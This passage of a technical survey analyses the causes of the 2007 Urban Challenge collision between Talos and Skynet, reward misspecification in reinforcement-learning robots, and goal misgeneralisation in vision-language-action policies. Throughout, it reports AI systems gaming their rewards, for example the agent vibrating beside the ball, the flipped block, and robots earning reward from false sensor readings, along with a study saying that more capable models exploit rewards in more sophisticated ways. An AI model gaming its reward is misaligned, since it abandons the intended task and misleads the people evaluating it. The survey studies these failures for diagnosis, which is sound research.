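| Skynet's low speed (it moves at over 3.0 m/s) | Talos's software predicts Skynet's path and gives way | Fletcher and colleagues |
| Talos's high threshold (MIT sets it below 1.5 m/s) | Talos gives way if it detects the movement early enough, but stops for more phantom vehicles elsewhere | Inference |
| The phantom obstacle | Skynet does not reverse, and may clear the junction before Talos arrives | Inference |
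| Skynet's rule about cars outside its lane | Skynet may wait for Talos to pass | Inference |
| Talos's strict lane limits in an emergency | Talos has more room to steer away | Fletcher and colleagues recommend the change; that it would have prevented this collision is inference |

The inference about the phantom is fairly weak. Skynet braked repeatedly at this corner during the race, so it might still have been there when Talos arrived even without the phantom.

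Fletcher and colleagues also ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recorded images. It found both Skynet and the chase vehicle, but only in a fraction of the frames, and it also reported vehicles among the trees. They concluded that such a detector could possibly have helped Talos keep its distance, but did not claim that it would have prevented the collision.

Logs are less useful for the early causes because each car was reacting to the other. If a replay gives Talos the correct lane width, Talos stays behind the chase vehicle, and from then on its recorded sensor data show the junction from positions it would not have reached. Working out what would have happened next requires a simulator that runs both cars. Leonard and colleagues had considered building one to run their software against itself, but decided they lacked the time. They later wrote that it would have been quite useful and might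 have exposed these problems before the race.

Researchers have since worked on automating parts of this process. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for analysing causes in recordings of driverless-car accidents. *ROCAS* (2024) describes a method that alters the physical scene and the software's settings to find the object that triggered an accident and the setting that allowed it. For this collision, such a method might identify Skynet as the trigger and the 3.0 m/s threshold as the setting. It could miss the lane bug, because that was an error in the code and not a setting.

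### Perception errors and misplaced priorities

The phantom obstacle is a plain competence failure. Without it, Skynet's planner would have had no blockage to recover from. The widened lane is also a competence failure, because Talos's map of the road was wrong, and with a correct map Talos would have queued.

The result for the speed threshold depends on when the replay starts. Skynet was standing still when Talos pulled out to overtake, so Talos would still have pulled out if its software had been given Skynet's true position and speed. Once Skynet moved off, the label "static" was wrong. Given a correct speed of 1.5 m/s, the three-second prediction would have reserved about 4.5 metres in front of Skynet, and Talos might have stopped. True-state replay therefore shows a competence failure in the last few seconds but not in the decision to overtake.

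That decision went wrong because MIT's software had no category for a stationary car that might drive off. Human drivers allow for this. Earlier in the race, a chase vehicle's driver mounted the kerb to get round a paused Skynet, although there was room to pass in front of it. Several other teams' software recorded whether a stopped object had ever moved. MIT could have done the same, but with its 3.0 m/s threshold for movement, the software would not have detected Skynet's slow movements in the junction.

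The scoring test is to work out which action the planner's rules favoured. Talos's planner scored each path by adding the time needed to reach the goal to a penalty for passing close to obstacles or lane boundaries, and it preferred the lowest score. Waiting behind an object that will never move takes forever, so a planner that treats Skynet as permanent should choose to pass it at any finite penalty. If the planner instead correctly predicted that Skynet would soon be gone, waiting might take 15 seconds in total and overtaking 6. Overtaking would still have the lower score if its penalty were worth less than 9 seconds. The objective itself would then favour a close pass over a short wait, even with perfect perception.

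The lane limits are a clearer case of objective misspecification. *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) lists staying in lane, excess delay, vehicle separation and collisions among DARPA's evaluation criteria. It doesn't rank them, but an organiser is unlikely to prefer a collision to a car briefly crossing a lane boundary. Talos's emergency planner could not cross a boundary to avoid a collision, and Fletcher and colleagues argued that it should have put avoiding the collision first. Both teams had tuned their cars to get into lane quickly because one qualifying test involved merging through heavy traffic beside concrete barriers. The road where the cars collided was one-way, so there was no oncoming traffic to avoid, but they were still tuned to get into lane quickly.

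Teams were still adjusting the balance between making progress and keeping their distance a few days before the race. In that merging test, Talos at first waited for a 13-second gap in traffic and completed seven laps in 24 minutes. With a 9-second gap, it completed ten laps in 12 minutes. Rauskolb reported that judges paused Caroline for waiting too long and demanded more progressive behaviour. After the team changed its settings, Caroline drove swiftly but failed to give way to oncoming traffic, so the team had to change them again.

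Fletcher and colleagues saw the lane bug as a gap in testing that left little to analyse, and the other causes as harder design problems. Fixing the bug would probably have prevented this collision, and the evidence for that is among the strongest for any of the causes. But the fix would not have made Talos safe around slow cars, because Talos had already hit Caroline in an area with no lanes to widen.

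## Rewards and scoring rules that pointed at the wrong thing

MIT's engineers wrote Talos's priorities by hand, as penalties and limits in its planner. In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward and the software learns behavior that increases it, so a mistake in the reward can give a robot a target that nobody programmed.

### The agent that vibrated beside the ball

The best-known football case appears in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). The computer scientists David Andre and Astro Teller had rewarded a football-playing agent for touching the ball. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

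This account is second-hand. Andre and Teller's *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), which describes the team they entered at RoboCup 1998, does not mention the vibrating agent, and neither does the longer version they wrote before the competition. Their team played in the simulation league, where programs control software players, so the vibrating agent was probably simulated too. It is unclear exactly how its reward worked or whether it ever played a match.

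Some invented numbers show how vibrating can be the best policy. Suppose touching the ball earns 0.1 a second, and a goal earns 5 and ends the episode. Learning software usually discounts later rewards, here by a factor γ of 0.99 for each second of delay. An agent that stays at the ball forever collects

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

A goal scored after 20 seconds is worth 5 × 0.99²⁰, or about 4.1. If the agent also touches the ball throughout those 20 seconds, it earns another 1.8, for a total of 5.9, which is still much less than 10.

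Scoring sooner would not change the agent's choice. Whenever it has a chance to score, it can take 5 now or stay and collect 10 over time, so scoring is better only if a goal is worth more than 10. The choice also depends on the discount. With a discount factor of 0.95 per second, staying forever is worth only 2, so the agent should score.

With these numbers, the agent earns more by spending more time at the ball. If each separate touch earned 0.1 instead, ten touches a second would earn about 100 in total, and the agent would gain by touching the ball as fast as it could, which would explain the vibration.

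### Why designers reward anything except goals

A team that starts with random behaviour almost never scores, so a reward for goals alone gives it nothing to learn from. Andre and Teller used genetic programming, which breeds new programs from the more successful ones, and scored each team of eleven players on an ordered list of criteria. Lower scores were better.

| Element, least important first | Effect on the score |
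|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | Up to 0.001 |
| Kicking the ball | Up to 0.01 |
| Keeping the ball out of the team's own half | Up to 0.1 |
| Turning and running forward at least once | Up to 1 |
| Scoring goals | 1 per goal, up to 10 |
| Result of the game | 10 for a win, 30 for a draw, 40 for a loss |

Under this list, tapping the ball all match could improve a team's score by at most 0.01, while a single goal improved it by 1. According to the longer version of the paper, a kick counted in full only if the ball rolled out of kicking range, so tiny taps would have earned nothing. Each team also had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds before it could play an opponent. Any one of these rules would have stopped a vibrating agent from doing well, but Andre and Teller did not say they introduced them for that reason.

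They intended each element to outweigh all the lesser ones combined, but the list does not quite achieve this. A team that lost 11–10 would score 40 − 10 = 30, the same as a team that drew 0–0, and the minor elements would then determine which team ranked higher. Such a result is unlikely, but comparing extreme cases is an easy way to check a reward before training.

The team won one match, drew one and lost one at RoboCup 1998, and 17 teams finished above it. Andre and Teller reported that it drew with the winner of its group by using an offside trap that had evolved in training. The designers had not written this tactic, but the ordered list allowed it, and in this case it served the real objective.

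### Shaping that cannot favour a loop

An ordered list makes the intermediate rewards too small to matter once a team can score. Ng and colleagues found a way to add intermediate rewards of any size without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A state here means a full description of the situation, such as the positions of the robot and the ball. Moving from state s to state s' then earns an extra reward of

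F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Suppose the robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

When the added rewards along a path are summed, every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Without discounting (γ = 1), a loop that ends where it began adds exactly zero. With discounting, one lap can add or subtract a little, but the last potential is multiplied by γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the number of steps n grows. Every endless path from the same starting state therefore receives the same total, −Φ(s₀), so the added rewards cannot make circling better than scoring.

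To give the vibrating agent a reward of this kind, let the potential be 1 when the agent is touching the ball and 0 otherwise, with γ still 0.99 a second. The agent gains 0.99 for reaching the ball, loses 1 for leaving it, and loses 0.01 for each second it stays. If it leaves after a second, the loss of 1 is discounted to 0.99, which cancels the gain. If it stays forever, the discounted penalties also add up to 0.99, so the total is again zero. The best behavior now depends on the goal, which is worth about 4.1. The extra reward still helps learning, because an agent that has never scored receives 0.99 as soon as it reaches the ball.

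Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, made the same point with a bicycle example. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal and nothing for steps away from it. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so every round trip earns 1. Without discounting, an agent can collect more than 100 points by going back and forth. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, so that the added reward is a difference in potential, a round trip loses 2, as it did originally.

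In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for steering away. Klassen quotes their report that the program drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

### The proof and its conditions

Loops earn nothing extra because the sum cancels, but the theorem is more general. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Ng and colleagues showed that adding F changes this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, the best action remains the best. The same subtraction applies to the value of any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

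The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The task must be a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. The potential must depend only on the state.
- The γ in F must be the same discount that the learning software uses.
- Without discounting, every policy must eventually reach a final state in which the agent can earn nothing more.
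- The final state should have a potential of zero. If training ends while the agent is touching the ball, and the software leaves the potential at 1, the agent keeps a bonus that nothing cancels.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward that isn't a difference in potential may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Many such rewards still work well, but without a guarantee that covers every task.

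Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) describe the guarantee as applying to a single agent, which raises a further difficulty for football. In a match between learning robots, the best policy for one depends on what the others are learning, so a designer can't apply the theorem to each robot separately and assume that it covers the team.

Potential-based shaping also doesn't correct a bad original reward. If the designer's real objective is possession and the reward for it already favours standing still, the shaped version will too. Shaping doesn't ensure that the software finds the best policy either, although a well-chosen potential helps. Klassen noted that learning becomes easy if the potential equals the best total reward available from each state. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, an agent crossed a grid on which each move went the intended way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise.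 They estimated the number of moves remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of this estimate as the potential.

### Three rewards from simulated football

Rewards in simulated football often mix terms that are safe from loops with terms that are not. *Deep Q-Network for AI Soccer* (2022) describes a reward of the form

C₁ + C₂ × (previous distance − current distance),

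where the distance is from the ball to the opponents' goal. The second term is close to a difference in potential, since moving the ball back loses what moving it forward earned. The first is a fixed amount that depends on the region of the field. It is positive when the ball and the players are near the opponents' goal, because they are then likely to score, so in principle a team could keep collecting it there without shooting.

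*Kick-motion Training with DQN in AI Soccer Environment* (2022) uses a contact term of −0.1 at each step until the robot touches the ball, and zero afterwards. A robot can therefore gain from this term by touching the ball sooner, but not by touching it again.

A third example is harder to judge. *Designing a skilled soccer team for RoboCup* (2023) describes a reward for pushing the ball, which the software updates every 0.32 seconds. Progress towards the target earns at most 0.02 per update. Having a teammate closer to the ball than any opponent earns up to 0.30, with the maximum reached when the difference is 0.75 metres. A robot that kept the ball still while its team had that advantage would therefore earn 0.30 out of a possible 0.32. The designers stated that they wanted possession and progress to come before speed, so slow play alone would not show that they had misspecified the reward.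 An investigator would have to ask them how much progress they were willing to give up.

### Small humanoids that rolled or stood still

A physical robot has objectives that a simulated player can ignore, such as not breaking. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues trained agents in simulation and ran them on 51-centimetre-tall humanoids that played one against one. Their paper, *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports several unwanted behaviours and how the researchers removed them.

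When the reward depended only on goals scored and conceded, the agents never learned to get up. They rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. The researchers then added rewards for walking forward and towards the ball, and a penalty for being on the ground. Agents trained this way learned to get up and stand still, but never to walk or score.

The scoring test from earlier shows that the second result was a failure of learning, even though the two results look like opposite mistakes in the reward. The second reward ranked walking and scoring above standing still, but the agents failed to discover how to do either. Haarnoja and colleagues concluded that learning to get up and to play football at the same time was too difficult. Raising the reward for goals might have done little to fix this.

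Rolling is a less clear example of a misdirected reward. The researchers called it a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes do not improve although a better one exists. A rolling agent could probably have received more reward by learning to walk. But the reward for a goal was the same even if the agent scored it from the floor, and the designers evidently valued such goals less.

The researchers changed both the training and the reward. They trained one policy to get up and another to score against an opponent that fell over almost immediately, then used both to guide a single agent until it performed well enough to learn without them. While an agent was on the ground, it received a fixed penalty and none of the positive rewards, even if a goal went in, so it had no reason to score by rolling.

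Two other problems came from moving to real robots. Fast steps and hard kicks stressed the knees enough to break gears, so the researchers added a penalty for torque peaks above 5 newton metres. The agents also leaned forward, which made them faster in simulation but often made the real robots fall. Adding a reward for staying within 11.5 degrees of upright reduced this. With both terms, the robots rarely broke knee gears and still scored and defended well.

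The knee damage is a fairly clear case of objective misspecification, because the designers cared about the gears but the reward didn't account for them. The leaning came from both a reward that favoured speed and a simulator that made leaning look safer than it was. A more accurate simulator might have prevented the leaning without a change to the reward.

### The 2024 winners and the ball-bumping trick

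*Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (Labiosa, Wang et al., 2024) describes a team from the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Texas that used learned policies in real RoboCup matches. The team won the Challenge Shield, the five-a-side and generally less competitive division of the Standard Platform League, winning seven of its eight games and outscoring its opponents 39–7. The robots used B-Human's software to see, locate themselves and walk. Four learned policies controlled where the robots went and how they played the ball, and hand-written rules determined which policy was used.

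The policy for contested balls earned rewards for moving towards the ball, moving the ball towards the goal and scoring. On real robots, it was slow when far from the ball, kicked imprecisely and performed poorly near the goal. Labiosa and colleagues blamed differences between simulation and reality, not the reward. They trained separate policies for midfield and for the area near the goal.

The designers rewarded the near-goal policy for scoring and penalised it for letting the ball get too far from the goal, with some further shaping. It learned to bump the ball towards the goal with small sideways movements, which worked better than kicking. This looks rather like the vibrating agent, which also made small movements against the ball instead of the kick people might expect. But bumping served the designers' objective because it moved the ball into the goal, and they let the robots use the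 policy over a larger area. Odd movement is therefore weak evidence of a bad reward unless someone also checks what the movement achieved.

Tests of this policy also show that simulated scores can be misleading. Labiosa and colleagues compared a version trained in a simple simulator with one trained in a detailed simulator. Against a simulated goalkeeper and defender, the first scored in 62 of 100 attempts and the second in 60. On real robots, the first scored in four of ten attempts and the second in nine. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, but a team that looked only at the simulated results would have had no reason to choose the version trained in the detailed simulator.

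### When the robot calculates its own reward

A simulator tracks the ball's true position, so it can reward real progress. A robot learning on a real field may have only its own estimates. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) trained a Nao to dribble a ball into a goal under these conditions. If the robot wrongly estimates that the ball has crossed the line, it earns 10 points without scoring. Everitt and colleagues analysed this kind of problem, in which a faulty sensor corrupts the reward.

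To limit such errors, the researchers rewarded the robot for approaching the ball, facing it and moving it towards the goal only while it could see the ball continuously. Otherwise, a false detection or a sudden correction to the ball's estimated position could look like progress. They also capped the reward for approaching or facing the ball in a single step. They tracked real goals separately from the goals counted in the reward, because a robot that had learned to produce false goals could otherwise appear to be improving.

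Gao and colleagues also changed the reward to avoid a problem much like the vibrating agent's. Kicking the ball forward moves it away from the robot, so a simple reward for closeness would penalise a good kick. They switched off the approach term when the ball was moving towards the goal.

Because terms are switched on and off, the shaping is no longer a difference in potential. In principle, a robot could back away from the ball with its head turned, lose no points for the lost progress, and then earn points by approaching again. A separate penalty discourages this. It reaches 0.5 per step once the robot has not seen the ball for half a second, so 20 such steps cancel out the reward for a goal.

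In simulation, a basic policy without memory touched the ball in 35% of attempts and ran out of time in 47%. With the same reward function, two policies that could remember earlier observations touched it in 87% and 99% of attempts. This suggests that the basic policy's main problem was its lack of memory, as Gao and colleagues argued, rather than the large penalty, which might be expected to make a robot stand and watch the ball because waiting loses only 0.001 per step. On the real robot, the better of the two policies with memory scored nine goals during a training run of about an hour, while the basic one scored none.

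Designers can sometimes leave out such terms if the robots get enough practice in simulation. *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that agents rewarded for playing football learned to search for the ball and block shots, with no separate reward for finding the ball. Using fewer terms gives designers fewer chances to make a mistake, but a robot that learns from an hour on a real field will probably need more guidance.

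### Competition rules as objectives

A competition's scoring rules are also a written objective, and the teams, rather than the robots, try to do well under them. UT Austin Villa's fallen robots stayed down near midfield and took the penalty, and B-Human's lost robots kicked the ball off the field to work out which goal was their own. In both cases the programmers had studied the rules and found that an odd-looking action was the best one available; the robots themselves had no reward to exploit.

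The scoring test also applies to the organisers, who design the rules. They presumably did not want robots to avoid confusion by lying on the field. If the penalty for lying down is smaller than the risk that lying down removes, changing the rules would be more effective than complaining to the team. The same is true of RoboCup@Home's lack of a penalty for following a stranger. The Subterranean Challenge's limit on reports shows how organisers can prevent a bad incentive.

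Such cases are easier to investigate than the vibrating agent because the programmers knew what they were doing and could explain it afterwards, as both teams did. A learned policy leaves no explanation, so the investigator has to compare its behaviour with the reward.

### Why reward errors are rare in the records

Competition records contain far fewer reward errors than perception and localisation errors. Football teams describe false balls and flipped poses year after year, while the vibrating agent is known mainly because Ng and colleagues used it as an example.

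Much of the difference comes from how teams have built their robots. According to *Genetic Programming Produced Competitive Soccer Softbot Teams for RoboCup97*, every other entry in that year's simulated competition used cooperative behaviour written by people. Labiosa and colleagues believed their 2024 team was the first in the Standard Platform League to use reinforcement learning successfully for high-level decisions. A team that writes its robots' decisions by hand has no reward to get wrong, though it can still set the wrong priorities, as MIT did with Talos's lane limits. The team would probably list such a mistake in its debrief as a bug or a missing behaviour.

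Reward errors are also easier to catch before a match. A shoe causes trouble only when someone wearing it walks onto the field, but an agent with a bad reward repeats the same behaviour across training runs. Its designers can change the reward and retrain, and may never report the error. Haarnoja and colleagues described their rolling agents because they were testing what happened without parts of their method, and their final robots showed no sign of the problem.

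Collections from other areas of AI suggest that many such errors occur in development. The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) gathered about 60 examples of systems that earned a reward without doing the intended task. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, but it turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. The collection combined existing lists with contributions from researchers, so it shows that these errors recur but can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

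The records probably also miss errors whose effects are harder to spot than a vibrating agent. A robot whose reward makes it slightly too cautious near opponents looks like a weak player, and its team may spend months improving its walking. The team could find the mistake by comparing the reward for cautious and bold play in the same logged situation, but it has to suspect the reward before it will try this.

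Reward errors may become more common in competition as more teams use learning for decisions as well as for walking. Better learning software won't necessarily reduce them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, found that more capable models exploit their rewards in more sophisticated ways, with mixed evidence on whether they do so more often. Most football policies are far simpler than those models, so the finding may not apply to them. Teams could make this easier to check by keeping every version of a reward and noting the behaviour that led to each change.

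## Learned robot policies that go for the wrong object

Teams can also train a robot without writing a reward. People steer it through a task many times by remote control, and a network learns to reproduce their movements. This removes the risk of a badly written reward, but the robot can still reach for the wrong object. When it does, its log contains less evidence for an investigator to use.

### One network from camera to arm

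Many of these robots run a vision-language-action model, a single network that converts camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", into movements. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes a modified version of π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence. An image encoder turns the pictures from the robot's head and wrist cameras into lists of numbers. A language model already trained on text and images combines these with the task and the positions of the robot's joints. A smaller network, the action expert, then refines random numbers in several steps into 30 movement commands, which cover about a second. The robot carries out the first 26 and uses the last four to make a smooth transition to the next sequence.

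A learned policy may not have a separate detector or strategy whose output a log could record, as a typical football robot's software does. If the arm then moves towards the wrong tin, no variable in the log identifies the tin it was going for.

The training method also leaves room for a wrong target. For each moment of a demonstration, the network receives the images o and the instruction l, and the demonstrator's movement a serves as the right answer. In simplified form, training reduces the average of

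‖π(o, l) − a‖²,

where π(o, l) is the movement the network proposes. Suppose that in the demonstrations each arrangement of objects always came with the same instruction. The arrangement then gives the instruction away, so l = f(o) for some function f. A network that ignores the words and computes π(o, f(o)) makes the same movements on every demonstration and has the same error. Training therefore gives it no reason to use the words.

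### Substitutes for a replay

Because there is no logged belief to correct, an investigator can instead change the scene and run the policy again, which is much easier in a simulator than on a real table. For *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) saved the state of the robot and every object once per simulated second, so they could restart a failed run shortly before the mistake. They used the saved states mainly to practise recoveries, but an investigator could restore the same moment with two objects swapped.

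One rerun per condition is not enough. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran the policy that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework. They used the published network and settings, but on three tasks the score differed from the official one by more than 27%. They suspected small random changes in the simulator's lighting, shadows and textures as the cause. A difference between two single runs could therefore come from these changes rather than from the exchanged object.

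Another substitute, which requires no new runs, is to keep the images and change only the other inputs. In *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026), the runners-up in the 2026 challenge, varied the stage, an input number that indicates progress through the task. For 2,000 moments from demonstrations of one task, they fed the network each possible stage in turn and measured how far its proposed movements departed from the demonstrator's. The stage mattered much more at some points than at others, and most of all at the end. Changing the instruction instead would show whether the words affect the movement.

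Investigators can also look inside the network with attention maps, which show the parts of an image it draws on most when it chooses a movement. These maps can't settle what the network took an object to be. For the 2025 winners' network, they were nearly useless at first. The same few cells stood out in all three cameras whatever was in view, and 12 of them received 31.9% of all the attention given to images. In their 2026 report, Larchenko and colleagues traced this to the pretrained image encoder, which used those cells to hold surplus attention. After they gave the network separate places for the surplus, its attention followed the objects and the grippers.

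Failures are easier to diagnose when designers add a readable variable to the policy. Larchenko and colleagues found that their 2026 policy sometimes tried to pick up books before it had put the storage box in position, although its stage estimate was correct. This amounts to a small true-state replay. Since the estimate was correct, the fault lay in how the network used it.

### The agent that ran past the coin

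In the coin game that Langosco and colleagues used to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, each training episode ended when the agent reached the coin at the end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, they counted runs in which the agent ran past it to the end separately from runs in which the agent died or got stuck, which they classed as failures of capability.

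An agent that has learned the wrong goal can still succeed often. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, trained a similar agent on 100,000 generated levels, and it still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. This is weak evidence that the agent had learned to seek the coin, because a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the small difference could have come from learning to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends. Many coins presumably lay on the way to the end of the level. Similarly, a robot that always reaches for the middle of the table will often pick up the right object.

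Training on a limited range of coin positions can prevent this. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to collect them anywhere. The *CoinRun* follow-up also tested a method that keeps learning in the new levels without reward information. An agent using this method turned back for the coin in situations where the standard agent stayed stuck.

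These agents played a simple game and received no instructions. A robot given an instruction could in principle use it to tell two goals apart, but only if training taught it to rely on the words.

### Soup, sauce and salad dressing

Most tests of this question use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes its four suites. One varies where the objects are, another varies which objects are present, a third varies the goal in a fixed scene, and the last combines all three in longer tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from imperceptibly small shifts in the objects' starting positions. Policies that scored above 90% might simply have memorised the movements.

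To find out, the researchers changed the scenes and the instructions. In one task, the instruction was to put the salad dressing in the basket. When they replaced the dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm fetched the dressing as before. Each result is a single example, and the only right response to a missing bottle is perhaps to stop, which no demonstration had shown. But a network is unlikely to mistake an empty patch of table for a bottle, so the second result suggests that the arm was going to the bottle's usual position.

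The models OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object had moved more than 0.2 units of simulated distance. The newer π0.5 still worked up to about 0.4 units. In the suite that varies the goal, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts after objects had moved, while the other two never did.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and changed the object named in the instruction. "Pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce", with both in the scene. Success fell almost to zero, and in recordings the arm still tended to go for the original object. Adding distracting objects made little difference to five of the models, but moving the target sharply reduced success.

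When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero, so the policies were not simply replaying movements. They needed the images, but apparently used them more to recognise a familiar scene and guide the gripper than to find the named object.

Fei and colleagues also left the instruction blank. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as before on the suite that varies the objects, and they reported a significant drop only on the long tasks. The lack of a significant drop on the suite that varies the goal is hard to explain. One scene there supports ten goals, so a policy without instructions should succeed about one time in ten unless something else in the scene indicates the goal.

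A later experiment, reported in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), fits that design better. It replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0 then succeeded in 43.4% of attempts when the objects varied but only 2.2% when the goal varied. Adding a method for steadying the model's response to language raised these rates to 96.2% and 5.4%. Because the command named no object, the policy must have used the scene to determine what to fetch. The 96.2% success rate is impressive if the aim is to cope with garbled speech, but it also means that the policy hardly needs instructions for those tasks.

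The largest recent test explains much of this pattern. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) ran 21,350 episodes, mainly with OpenVLA-OFT. It kept the starting scene the same but gave the arm the instruction for a different task that was possible in that scene. The policy followed the new instruction in the suite where the instruction is the only clue to the goal, but ignored it in the suite where the layout already predicts the task. Both results are what one would expect from the training formula.

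Training data may often have this defect. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot training sets in which fewer than 2% of instructions were linguistically unique. Repetitive wording doesn't necessarily make instructions redundant, since "pick up the soup" and "pick up the sauce" could each occur thousands of times in the same scene. But a large number of demonstrations doesn't guarantee varied language.

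### Newer models

Newer models cope better with changed scenes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports an average of 85.31% on LIBERO-Plus for OpenPI, a model from the π family. The best model in Fei and colleagues' original results averages about 73% over the seven kinds of change, although the two averages may weight them differently. But OpenPI came only fourth in a separate test with reworded instructions, and the model that came first in that test was third on LIBERO-Plus. A model that can find the soup in poor light may still fetch it when someone asks for the sauce.

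Researchers have mostly responded to these results with new training methods. *APT* (2026) pretrains the action expert to improve how a policy follows new instructions. In its comparison on chained tasks, π0.5 failed all 20 trials, and every failure involved language. In 12 trials the robot did the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong time, and in 8 it had the right subtask but got the named object or place wrong. The new method made such failures much rarer but did not eliminate them. Twenty trials of one kind of task are a small sample, but they show that wrong targets can account for most of a fairly recent model's failures when the task depends on instructions.

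### Poor perception or a different goal

A policy that fetches soup when asked for sauce may be unable to tell the tins apart or to connect the word with the tin, which would be a competence failure. Or it may be able to do both but have learned to take whatever action is usually correct for that layout, which would be goal misgeneralisation.

Changing the instruction and the layout separately helps narrow down why a policy goes for the wrong object. Suppose that in training the soup tin always stood on the left and the sauce tin on the right, and the instruction always named the soup. The table shows which tin each kind of policy would pick up.

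| Instruction and layout | Follows the instruction | Always fetches soup | Always reaches left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Soup", usual places | Soup | Soup | Soup |
| "Sauce", usual places | Sauce | Soup | Soup |
| "Soup", places exchanged | Soup | Soup | Sauce |
| "Sauce", places exchanged | Sauce | Soup | Sauce |

Swapping only the instruction shows that the policy ignores the words, but not whether it always reaches for the soup or always reaches left. If the investigator swaps both the instruction and the tins' positions, a policy that always reaches left picks up the correct tin and appears to follow the instruction. The investigator therefore needs to test all four combinations of instruction and position, with several runs of each.

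Even then, a policy that cannot tell the tins apart might default to the usual place, and its choices would also match the last column. The investigator therefore needs to know whether the same network can distinguish the tins when the task requires it.

Researchers can find out by adding a second set of training scenes, with the same two tins, in which the layout is unrelated to which one the robot should fetch. If the network picks the right tin in those scenes but ignores the instruction in the first set, it can distinguish the tins and interpret the instruction, so it has learned a different goal for the familiar layout. If it fails in both sets, the problem is in perception or language. Replacing the sauce with something that looks nothing like the soup, such as a banana, then helps to show which. If the robot now follows the instruction, it probably could not tell the tins apart by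 sight.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* comes closest to this experiment, and its results favour the second reading for OpenVLA-OFT. Whether the policy followed the instruction depended on whether the layout revealed the task, which poor perception would not explain. But the two suites also differ in their objects and goals, so they are less closely matched than the two sets of scenes proposed here. Poor perception could more easily explain the 2025 results, especially where the named object had never been the target in that scene.

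Neither label may fit perfectly. A network that has never had to use the word "sauce" may have learned neither what it means nor a stable goal that conflicts with it. Shah and colleagues require that the system be capable of the intended task, so until someone shows that the policy can fetch the sauce in some version of the scene, it is safer to conclude that it was never taught to.

### Wrong objects in the BEHAVIOR Challenge

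LIBERO tests deliberately provoke one kind of error. The BEHAVIOR Challenge shows what else goes wrong when a robot attempts a whole household task, such as preparing a lunch box or putting shoes on a rack. The 2025 challenge gave entrants 50 tasks, 200 human demonstrations of each, and a simulated two-armed robot with a wheeled base. Each attempt was scored by the share of the task's goal conditions met at the end, and the winners averaged 26%.

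In their 2025 report, Larchenko and colleagues labelled the failures on 15 of the tasks. About a third were dexterity failures, in which the robot could not reliably pick things up or let them go. Others came from doing steps in the wrong order, falling over, getting stuck or behaving strangely in unfamiliar situations. Larchenko and colleagues had no category for going for the wrong object. The closest was a rare navigation failure in which the robot set off for a location that belonged to another task.

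Rasouli and colleagues studied the same policy independently. Eight robotics experts went through 500 recordings, ten for each task, and the researchers sorted the errors into ten types. Two of these types cover wrong targets. In semantic confusion, the robot mixes up objects, and in task confusion, it carries out steps from a different task. In one case the robot took a shoe to the kitchen and put it in the fridge, and in another it put a chicken on the shoe rack.

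A failed grasp was the most common error. The discussion also describes collisions and steps in the wrong order as common, but gives no percentage for mixed-up objects. The main count can't provide one, because it records each type of error at most once per task, however many of the ten attempts it affected. Wrong-object errors did occur, but nobody has published a firm figure for what share of the errors these were, and clumsiness was clearly the bigger problem.

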